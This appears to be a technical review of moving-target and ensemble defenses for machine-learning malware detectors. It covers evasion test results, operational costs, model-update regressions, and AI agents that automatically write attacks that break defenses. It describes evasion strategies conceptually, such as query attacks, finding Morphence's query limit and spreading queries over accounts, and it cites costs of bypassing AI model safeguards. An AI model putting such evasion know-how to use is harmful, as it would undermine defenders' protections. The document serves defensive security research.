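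Sengupta and colleagues measure how much there is to gain from switching with "differential immunity". If e is the percentage of images on which an attack fools a network, then for each attack they calculate

(highest e − lowest e + 1) / (highest e + 1)

and take the lowest result over all attacks. For the digit networks, this is the attack on the convolutional network, which fools between 63.6% and 88.4% of the time, giving about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The value is low because even the least affected network is usually fooled.

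Another weakness is that the table omits an attack that could lower accuracy further than any it lists. Song and colleagues point out that if there are only three to six networks and the attacker knows them all, one image might fool every network.

### StratDef: selecting different kinds of model

*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) is a moving-target defense designed specifically for malware detection. The defender starts with many candidate models, including decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, some with defenses of their own. The defender selects a varied group based on how well the candidates perform and how easily attacks transfer between them. If the defender has no information about likely attackers, they assume the strongest ones.

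StratDef picks one model at random to classify each input. The selection probabilities can be equal, come from a game like MTDeep's, or follow a ranking of the models' performance. The models themselves do not change, so an attacker can still study the group as a whole.

The four systems differ mainly in what changes and when.

| System | Type | What changes | When | Which model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
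| DeepMTD | Hybrid | The networks | When the device is idle | All of them vote |
| Morphence | Hybrid | The pool of models | After a set number of queries | The most confident one |
| MTDeep | Dynamic | The choice of network | At every input | One drawn with probabilities from a game |
| StratDef | Dynamic | The choice among different kinds of model | At every input | One drawn according to a chosen strategy |

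### How Rashid and Such tested them

In 2023, Rashid and Such tested all four systems on malware, along with majority voting, veto voting and a single network trained on attacks against other models. The two voting ensembles used the same models as StratDef, so differences between these three come from how each defense uses its models. Rashid and Such were testing their own design against others, which could have influenced the comparison.

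| Dataset | Programs | Samples per class | Features | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Android apps | 5,560 | 58,975 | Adding most features, removing some |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows programs | 19,696 | 22,761 | Adding features only |
| AndroZoo | Android apps from 2017–2018 | 15,778 | 10,000 | Adding most features, removing some |

The attacks used 229 to 234 malware samples from each dataset. Neither the black-box nor the gray-box attacker knew that the target was a moving-target defense, and both saw only the labels it returned.

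Only the gray-box attacker had the detector's training data. In the query attacks, the black-box attacker chose benign features at random to add, and could also remove some features from Android apps. The gray-box attacker started with the features most common in benign programs.

A fifth test reused changes that had worked on one malware sample to disguise others.

### How often the attacks succeeded

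The table shows average evasion rates, with the highest rates in parentheses.

| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 56% (96.3%) | 12.9% (42.3%) | 50.3% (96.1%) |
| Black-box query | 72% (99%) | 69% (91%) | 90.3% (100%) |
| Gray-box query | 84.6% (99%) | 91% (94%) | 79.6% (100%) |
| Reused changes | 20% (77%) | 4.7% (21%) | 3.3% (14.1%) |

The gray-box query averages also cover different limits on the number of queries, so they are not fully comparable with the black-box ones.

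The black-box transfer averages combine several versions of the attack. The most effective version checked each sample against four kinds of substitute model. On the Android data, it evaded most defenses at least 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for attacks that used only neural networks as substitutes. On AndroZoo, it evaded most of the moving-target defenses more than 80% of the time after labeling only about 100 samples.

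The gray-box transfer attack evaded the moving-target defenses at least 55% of the time on DREBIN and mostly more than 80% of the time on AndroZoo. On SLEIPNIR, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against the weakest defenses but never against StratDef. Access to the training data helped the attacker mainly against weak defenses. Against more dynamic ones, the detector's predictions were often more useful, perhaps because they showed how it used its models.

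Transfer attacks did worse on SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could only add features, but query attacks still did well. A defense can therefore look strong against transferred samples and still be easy to evade with repeated queries. On AndroZoo, less than 1% of transferred samples evaded StratDef, but the black-box query attack had an average evasion rate of 90.3% across the seven defenses. If this is a simple average, at least 32% of the samples must have evaded even the strongest defense.

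### Two defenses that barely moved

DeepMTD and MTDeep did poorly throughout, and neither changed its answers much. DeepMTD makes new networks only when it is idle, so it behaved almost like a fixed majority vote among 20 copies of one network. With the settings used, it classified a file as benign if 13 of the 20 agreed.

MTDeep's calculation always chose a single network and never used the other four. This can happen when one network is the best response to every attack in the calculation. Suppose network A catches 50% of malware under one attack and 70% under another, while B catches 40% and 30%. Using B at all would lower detection under either attack. But a fixed network lets the attacker develop new attacks against it, and the calculation includes only existing ones.

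In contrast, Sengupta, Kambhampati and Chakraborti (2019), in a conference poster on MTDeep, reported large gains from mixing networks. The difference suggests that the benefit depends on the networks having sufficiently different weaknesses.

These two results show that a defender needs to check that a moving-target defense actually changes its model, but they provide little evidence about whether regular changes would help.

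### Repeat evasion

The average repeat evasion rate over 100 submissions was 100% against every defense except StratDef. For transferred samples, the average rate against StratDef was 95% on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo.

This inconsistency makes an attack less reliable, but a sample with a 53% chance of passing each time has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. For black-box query attacks on DREBIN, even StratDef's repeat evasion rate was 100%, so random choice gave no protection against samples that had already evaded it.

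The measure is less informative for Morphence, which switched to a new pool of models after 1,000 queries. All 100 submissions would usually reach the same pool, so a score of 100% does not show that a sample would still evade detection after a switch.

### Where StratDef, Morphence and the veto held up

Morphence let through about 1% of transferred samples on SLEIPNIR, and it slightly outperformed the other moving-target defenses against query attacks that made few queries. StratDef was among the strongest defenses against transfer attacks on all three datasets. On DREBIN, the black-box query attack evaded StratDef only about 20% of the time.

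The veto was equally strong in that test, and no transferred sample evaded it on SLEIPNIR. Majority voting with the same models gave little protection against query attacks, so the models' diversity alone can't explain StratDef's advantage over majority voting. That advantage may come partly from the random choice and partly from using the stronger models more often. The repeat evasion rate of 100% on DREBIN suggests that the choice of models mattered more there.

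Both the veto and Morphence had higher false positive rates than StratDef, and the veto's was much higher than most. Rashid and Such therefore consider StratDef the more balanced option. But they did not compare the defenses at the same false positive rate, so the test does not show which would then catch the most attacks.

### When a change comes soon enough

Changing models can stop an attack only if the change comes before the attacker has finished. Black-box query attacks defeated most of the defenses within an average of 100 queries on the Android datasets and 150 on SLEIPNIR. Morphence kept each pool of models for 1,000 queries, so an attacker who started with a new pool could finish a 100-query attack and use the result for the remaining 900.

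Rashid and Such also showed how an attacker could find the limit. They submitted one input 10,000 times while nobody else was using Morphence. The answer was different between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between about 7,000 and 8,000. The second period lasted only about 1,000 queries, so the limit could not be higher than that. An attacker who knows this can plan to finish before the next change.

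On a busy service, other people's queries also count toward the limit. Suppose the models change every *Q* queries, an attack needs *a* queries, and the attacker sends a share *f* of all traffic. The service receives *a*/*f* queries during the attack. If *a*/*f* is at least *Q*, the models change at least once. Otherwise, an attack that starts at a random time has about an *a*/(*fQ*) chance of being interrupted.

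| Attacker's share of queries | Total queries during a 100-query attack | Pool changes if Q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% chance of one |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 |

The same limit therefore protects a busy service better than a quiet one. With a schedule based on time, protection depends on the attacker's speed instead of their share of traffic. Song and colleagues needed about 45 minutes to make 20 networks for recognizing road signs. In that time, an attacker sending one query a second could finish 27 attacks of 100 queries each. At one query a minute, a single attack would take 100 minutes, and an idle device could replace all 20 networks twice before it finished.

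Interrupting an attack is useful only if the new models make the attacker's progress worthless. In the 10,000-query test, only about three of ten pools seem to have labeled the input differently from the others. The test covered just one input, but it shows that new models can assign the same labels as the old ones. If the features an attacker has already added also work on the new models, the attacker can continue from there.

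A model change that comes too late to prevent an evasion may still limit how long the evasive sample works. This could help against an attacker who wants to use the same malware for months, but not against one who needs to get in only once.

### Limits of the evaluation

Because Rashid and Such did not build the altered programs, some attacks that succeeded in the tests might fail in practice.

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found that malware altered to evade one detector, for example by adding code to the end of the file, was much less successful against others, so majority voting stopped many of the attacks. This is more encouraging than the 2023 result for majority voting, but the 2024 attacks targeted a single detector, whereas the 2023 query attacks targeted the whole ensemble.

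The transfer rates also leave out malware that failed to fool the substitutes. Suppose an attacker starts with 200 malware samples, 50 of them fool enough substitutes, and 48 of those also evade the detector. The reported evasion rate would be 48/50, or 96%, but the attacker has succeeded with only 24% of the original samples. That difference matters to an attacker who needs a particular program to get through, but may not matter to one with plenty of malware. The query attacks did not use substitutes, so their high success rates do not have this problem.

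Rashid and Such used equal numbers of malicious and benign programs. DREBIN originally had 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and malware is even rarer in most real settings. The balance makes accuracy a poor guide to how many false alarms a defender would face, although it does not directly change the false positive rate. It may also affect what the models learn.

The study tested one main configuration of each defense. Morphence, for example, had only four models. Using more models or changing them more often might have made it stronger, but might also have caused more false alarms.

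### Recommendations for better movement

Rashid and Such still consider moving-target defenses promising, and make five recommendations:

- Avoid defenses that behave statically in practice.
- Use different families of models, such as random forests and support vector machines as well as neural networks.
- Do not let users' activity alone determine when the models change. A defender could use time or randomness instead.
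- Assume that attackers will discover settings such as the query limit.
- Watch for attacks in progress and respond to them.

The first two recommendations fit the results well, since the two defenses that hardly changed both used only neural networks and did poorly. But the study did not test the effects of movement and diversity separately. It also did not test a defense that changed its models at random times, so the third recommendation is a reasonable but untested response to Morphence's weakness.

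### Detecting suspicious query sequences

Most detectors classify each input separately, so they cannot detect when someone is gradually altering the same file. A stateful defense records earlier queries and looks for patterns among them. In the gray-box query attack, for example, each version of the malware adds a single feature to the previous one. A long series of such files should look suspicious, although a software developer testing small updates might produce a similar pattern.

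The defender could block the sender or change the models immediately. Even if the defense only makes attackers query more slowly, a scheduled model change is more likely to happen before they finish. Attackers could in turn spread their queries over many accounts or mix them with unrelated files.

Monitoring helps less against transfer attacks, because the attacker can learn from the detector's answers to a hundred unrelated programs, build the evasive sample privately and submit it once.

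*EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes one malware defense of this kind, MalProtect, which combines several signs of an attack rather than relying only on how similar queries are or how unusual an input looks. This matches Rashid and Such's call for greater awareness of attacks, and MalProtect could work alongside a moving-target defense.

### Designs and tests since 2023

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) follows some of these recommendations but not others. It combines a moving-target defense with majority voting, so that other models can compensate for those an attack fools. However, its ensemble consists of neural networks, whereas Rashid and Such recommended mixing different model families. Majority voting also did poorly against the 2023 query attacks, even with a more varied group of models. The combination could still do better if the set of voting models changes often enough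 and its members have different weaknesses.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* studies detectors that are updated every month to keep up with new malware. Each update combines a fixed set of older data with samples from the current month only. The paper compares nine training methods and examines whether the resistance to attacks that a detector learns from the older data carries over to the new month. The monthly data contains about three benign programs for every malicious one.

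The updates in that study are meant to keep the detector accurate as malware changes, not to confuse attackers. Most attackers would need far less than a month to send 100 queries, so these detectors have to resist evasion between updates.

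## The cost of running several or changing detectors

A defender has to run the extra detectors on every file, even though nearly all files are harmless. An attacker needs a new evasion method only when an old one stops working. A defense that makes evasion harder can therefore still cost more than it saves.

### False alarms in a million files

Suppose a company scans a million benign files a day with a detector whose false positive rate is 0.1%, which produces 1,000 false alarms. If it runs five such detectors, flags a file when any one of them does, and their mistakes are independent, the false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 4,990 false alarms a day. At ten minutes per alarm, the analysts' work grows from about 21 eight-hour shifts a day to 104.

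Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000. In tests by Rashid and Such, the veto's false positive rate was much higher than that of most other defenses.

To get back to 1,000 alarms, the company would have to run each of the five detectors at a false positive rate of about 0.02%. This lowers detection and makes the rate harder to measure. A test needs about 100,000 benign files to produce 100 false alarms at 0.1%, but 500,000 at 0.02%.

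Choosing one of the five detectors at random avoids the extra alarms only if the company scans each file once. If only one of the five flags a benign file, that file has a 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8% chance of raising at least one alarm in 20 scans. A product that scans files whenever someone opens them will scan a document in daily use that many times in about a month.

| Setup | Benign files that raise an alarm, per million |
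|---|---|
| One fixed detector, any number of scans | 1,000 |
| Veto over five detectors | 4,990 |
| Random choice among five, 1 scan | 1,000 |
| Random choice among five, 5 scans | 3,360 |
| Random choice among five, 20 scans | 4,930 |

With a fixed detector, the company can add its 1,000 false alarms to an allowlist and not see them again, but if it chooses among detectors at random, different files keep raising alarms for weeks.

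### Computing and delay

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured the time needed to combine different kinds of detection. Their system first compares a file with known signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. Boosted decision trees then examine features of the file, which take about 0.26 seconds to extract. Finally, a neural network processes a report of what the program does in an emulator, and producing that report takes about 8.1 seconds.

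The standard version sends the emulator every file that the first two stages do not block. Benign files therefore go through all three stages unless they are on an allowlist, and processing takes at least four seconds per file on average. At that speed, a million files would take 46 days, so a company that receives a million files a day would need about 46 copies of the system running in parallel.

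Ponte and colleagues made the system roughly ten times faster by using the emulator only when the decision trees were uncertain. The fastest version to train still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. But the standard version resisted evasion best in almost every test. In the fastest version, an attacker could often get past the whole system by evading only the decision trees.

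The attacks also slowed the system down by making files larger, which lengthened feature extraction, and by causing more malware to be sent to the emulator. Slow answers delay attackers too. At more than eight seconds per query, an attack with 500 queries would take over an hour for each malware sample.

Running more models does not always take more time. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors on an ordinary processor. The times in the table are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores. The robustness score summarizes how much altered malware a detector still catches as the changes get larger, with 1 being a perfect score.

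| Detector | Time per file | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.14 s | 0.80 |
| Neural network that reads 100 KB of the file | 0.02 s | 0.79 |
| Same type of network, vote over separate chunks | 0.01 s | 0.58 |
| Same type of network, vote over 100 copies with random bytes deleted | 3.0 s | 0.61 |

Voting over 100 copies took about 150 times as long as running the plain network once, and was less robust. Attacking the voting versions directly was impractical, so the researchers tested them on samples built against other detectors, which should have made them look more robust. The plain network's score may come partly from its short input, because it never reads content that an attacker adds further into the file.

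An ensemble has the lowest overhead when its members use the same features, since the defender extracts them only once. RHMD's extra hardware detectors also had low overhead, adding less than 2% to the processor's area. A member that uses different evidence, such as a program's behavior, adds more diversity but can take another eight seconds per file.

### Storage and secrets

Storing several models usually takes little space. MalConv, one of the neural networks in the benchmark, has about 1.07 million parameters, or 4.3 megabytes at four bytes each. Five networks of that size take up 21 megabytes. Sending all five to a million devices requires transferring 21 terabytes per update, compared with about 4 for a single network.

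The bigger problem is that an attacker who owns one of those devices can copy everything on it. Ponte and colleagues consider this realistic because vendors often store signatures and models on customers' computers. In their standard system, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them.

A vendor can keep its models on a server instead of on customers' machines, as *CloudAV* did with its antivirus engines. Attackers then have to send queries to study the models, but customers need a network connection and have to upload their files.

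If a secret leaks, the defender has to replace it. *CloudAV*-style servers make this easier because they leave fewer copies to update, but the new models still need training. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) describes a system that randomizes training, so a model retrained after a leak has different parameters and relies on different features. It also warns that keeping a larger set of classifiers up to date is hard.

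### Training and testing the members

Frequent retraining takes a lot of computation because there is so much new malware. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) reports that the testing institute AV-TEST sees about 450,000 new malware samples a day. At 8.1 seconds per sample, running one day's samples through an emulator would take 42 days of processing.

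Ensemble members can share these reports and the labels, so adding a second member does not double the cost. Training each member on separate data might make them more diverse, but each would have less data to learn from unless the defender paid for more labels.

Training time depends heavily on the type of model. The boosted trees in *EXE-Bench* took four minutes to train once the features were ready. Adversarial training is much slower, and the fastest earlier method that *EXE-Bench* cites took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. Training five such models one after another would take almost a month, so a defender could not replace all five every week without more hardware.

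The defender also has to test the combined decision of a fixed ensemble. If the defender chooses a member at random, every member needs its own test, because any of them may decide alone. If the defender rotates which members are active, five members allow 31 combinations and ten allow 1,023. Even for a three-stage system, Ponte and colleagues tested 37 configurations, most of which differed in their thresholds or training data.

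The tests need recent data as well. The email security company Abnormal AI often sets aside the most recent logs during training and uses them to compare the new model with the old one, according to its article *Building a System to Automatically Retrain and Launch Models*.

### When the answer changes

Picking a detector at random for each scan makes alerts hard to investigate. Suppose only one of five detectors flags a file, and an analyst rescans the file after an alert. The second scan has an 80% chance of labeling it benign, so the analyst may dismiss the alert as a mistake, even if the file is malware that evades the other four detectors.

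To reproduce a past decision, an analyst needs to know which detector made it and which version of that detector was running. The defender therefore has to log both for every decision and keep old models after replacing them. An attacker who obtains these logs can learn how the defense chooses its models.

Stored verdicts can also conflict. Many systems save a file's verdict to avoid scanning it again. If two servers scan the same file with different ensemble members, one may store "malicious" and the other "benign". The product might then block the file one day and allow it the next, and the customer would have no way of knowing which verdict was wrong.

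A defender could avoid much of this by using a secret key and the file's contents to choose the member. The same file would then go to the same member until the key or the models changed. Analysts could reproduce alerts, and repeated scans would not add false alarms. But an attacker could change one unimportant byte to get a new choice, so the method would do little to stop repeated submissions of malware.

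Replacing a model can also disrupt the rules around it. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, an account from the security company FireEye, gives the example of a system that raises an alert in either of two cases:

- The model gives a web address a malicious probability above 0.9.
- The probability is above 0.5 and the address is on a blocklist.

If a new model gives every ".com" address a higher score, the old alert thresholds may cause too many alerts even if the new model is more accurate. The defender then has to adjust the rules and test the whole system again.

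A patent by Rajamani, Song and colleagues, *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats*, describes a system that analyzes each disagreement between two versions of a model to decide how to handle the file. This could reduce unexplained changes, but it requires running both versions, at least for a while.

### Detections lost in an update

An update can improve a detector overall and still make it miss malware that it used to catch. Suppose that, out of 10,000 malware samples, a new model misses 300 that the old one caught and catches 400 that the old one missed. Its detection rate is one percentage point higher, but customers who encounter any of those 300 samples are worse off.

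*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classification, calls these new errors negative flips and measures them as a share of all N samples:

negative flip rate = (number of samples the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / N

Krisiloff found such errors in a malware detector built from boosted trees. Retraining it on its recent mistakes raised accuracy from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model made 246 errors that the old one had not (0.12% of the test files). Adding 100 trees to the old model instead of retraining it from scratch reduced the new errors to 113 and gave slightly better accuracy.

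Ghiani and colleagues measured the problem in Android malware detectors. They updated a neural network every three months on two collections of apps, ELSA and TESSERACT, and tested each version on past and current apps. "Lost" in the table is the average negative flip rate for malware per update.

| How the detector learned | ELSA: detected | ELSA: lost | TESSERACT: detected | TESSERACT: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
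| From new data only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| From all data so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |
| From new data, with a penalty for changed answers | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |

Retraining on all the data worked best overall but becomes impractical as the data grows. Other detectors lost more malware. A linear one lost up to 6.4% per update, and a network that reads an app's instructions lost 7.1% when it learned only from new data.

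The penalty comes from *Positive-Congruent Training*. If f is the new model and f_old is the old one, training adds a multiple of

Σ [α + β · (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

The penalty discourages the new model from giving outputs that differ from the old model's. It reduced losses on both collections, but the detector also caught less malware than it did without the penalty, especially on TESSERACT.

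The penalty conflicts with the purpose of a moving-target defense. Ghiani and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.5, so training pulls the new model toward the old one on every sample, even those the old one got wrong. Malware that evaded the old model is therefore probably more likely to evade the new one. A defender could set α to 0 to preserve only the old model's correct answers, but the two models might still have similar weaknesses.

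Updating a detector can also make it less resistant to attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes attacks that fail against the old model but succeed against the updated one. A defender who tests only unaltered malware would miss this.

### Agents that write adaptive attacks

Many published defenses failed only after an expert studied them and designed an attack. AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, may greatly reduce the effort this takes.

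*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could break 75 implementations of defenses for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a course that teaches people to attack such defenses. The agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

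In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real code broke 11 of the 51 defenses (about 21%), and the best on the course exercises broke 18 of 24. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses.

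In the March tests, attempts to break the defenses cost $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of the 51 real defenses, so each success cost only about $4, not counting the computer that ran the attacks.

The agents' failures are weak evidence that the remaining defenses were robust. None of the agents in the March tests broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct working copy of the classifier but rejected it because randomness kept the outputs from matching exactly. A more capable agent could overcome both problems without finding any new weakness in the defenses.

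These results come from 2025 models, so they probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that attacks developed by agents against language models beat more than 30 existing methods, and it argues that any new defense should have to withstand such attacks.

The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had the defense's code, and the images they altered did not have to run as programs. An attacker facing a malware detector on a server usually has neither advantage. An agent can write a program to average out a defense's random choices, but the attacker still has to send the extra queries without getting caught. Agents mainly reduce the skill and labor an attack requires, so defenses that force attackers to send more queries or make larger changes to their malware should hold up better than defenses that are only complicated to analyze.

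Defenders can also use agents, for example to test combinations of ensemble members before a release. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well agents attacked and repaired vulnerable software. Whether they were better at attack or repair depended on the system, the setting and the type of weakness. The study did not cover malware detectors, but its results give reason to doubt that cheaper labor will always favor the attacker.

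### Whether a small increase in cost deters attackers

Modest defenses are easiest to justify against attackers who earn little per target. Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 malicious emails and earns an average of one cent for each one that gets through. If developing an evasive version costs $60 and every email gets through, the profit is $40. If the defender randomly chooses one of two detectors for each email, and the emails evade only one of them, about half get through. The criminal then earns about $50 and loses about $10 overall.

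A defender's choices can still make a large difference to an attacker's costs, even with capable AI available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, tested the safeguards on four leading AI models rather than malware detectors. It put the cost of reliably getting around the safeguards at under $300 for two of the models. For the other two, it found no general method that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

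The argument against these defenses is that the criminal may not have to spend $60 on each campaign. If an agent can develop the evasive version for $5, the criminal makes $45 even when half the emails fail. The criminal can also reuse the method, and over 100 campaigns the original $60 comes to 60 cents each. Changing the detector can force the criminal to pay for development again, but only if the old method fails against the new models.

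The defender's costs may also be higher than the attacker's. In the veto example, analysts would spend 665 hours a day on the 3,990 extra false alarms. At $30 an hour, that is about $20,000 a day, which the company would pay even on days without an attack.

This does little to deter an attacker with a valuable target. Someone who expects to make $100,000 by breaking into one company can afford the $60, and may need to get only one file past the detectors.
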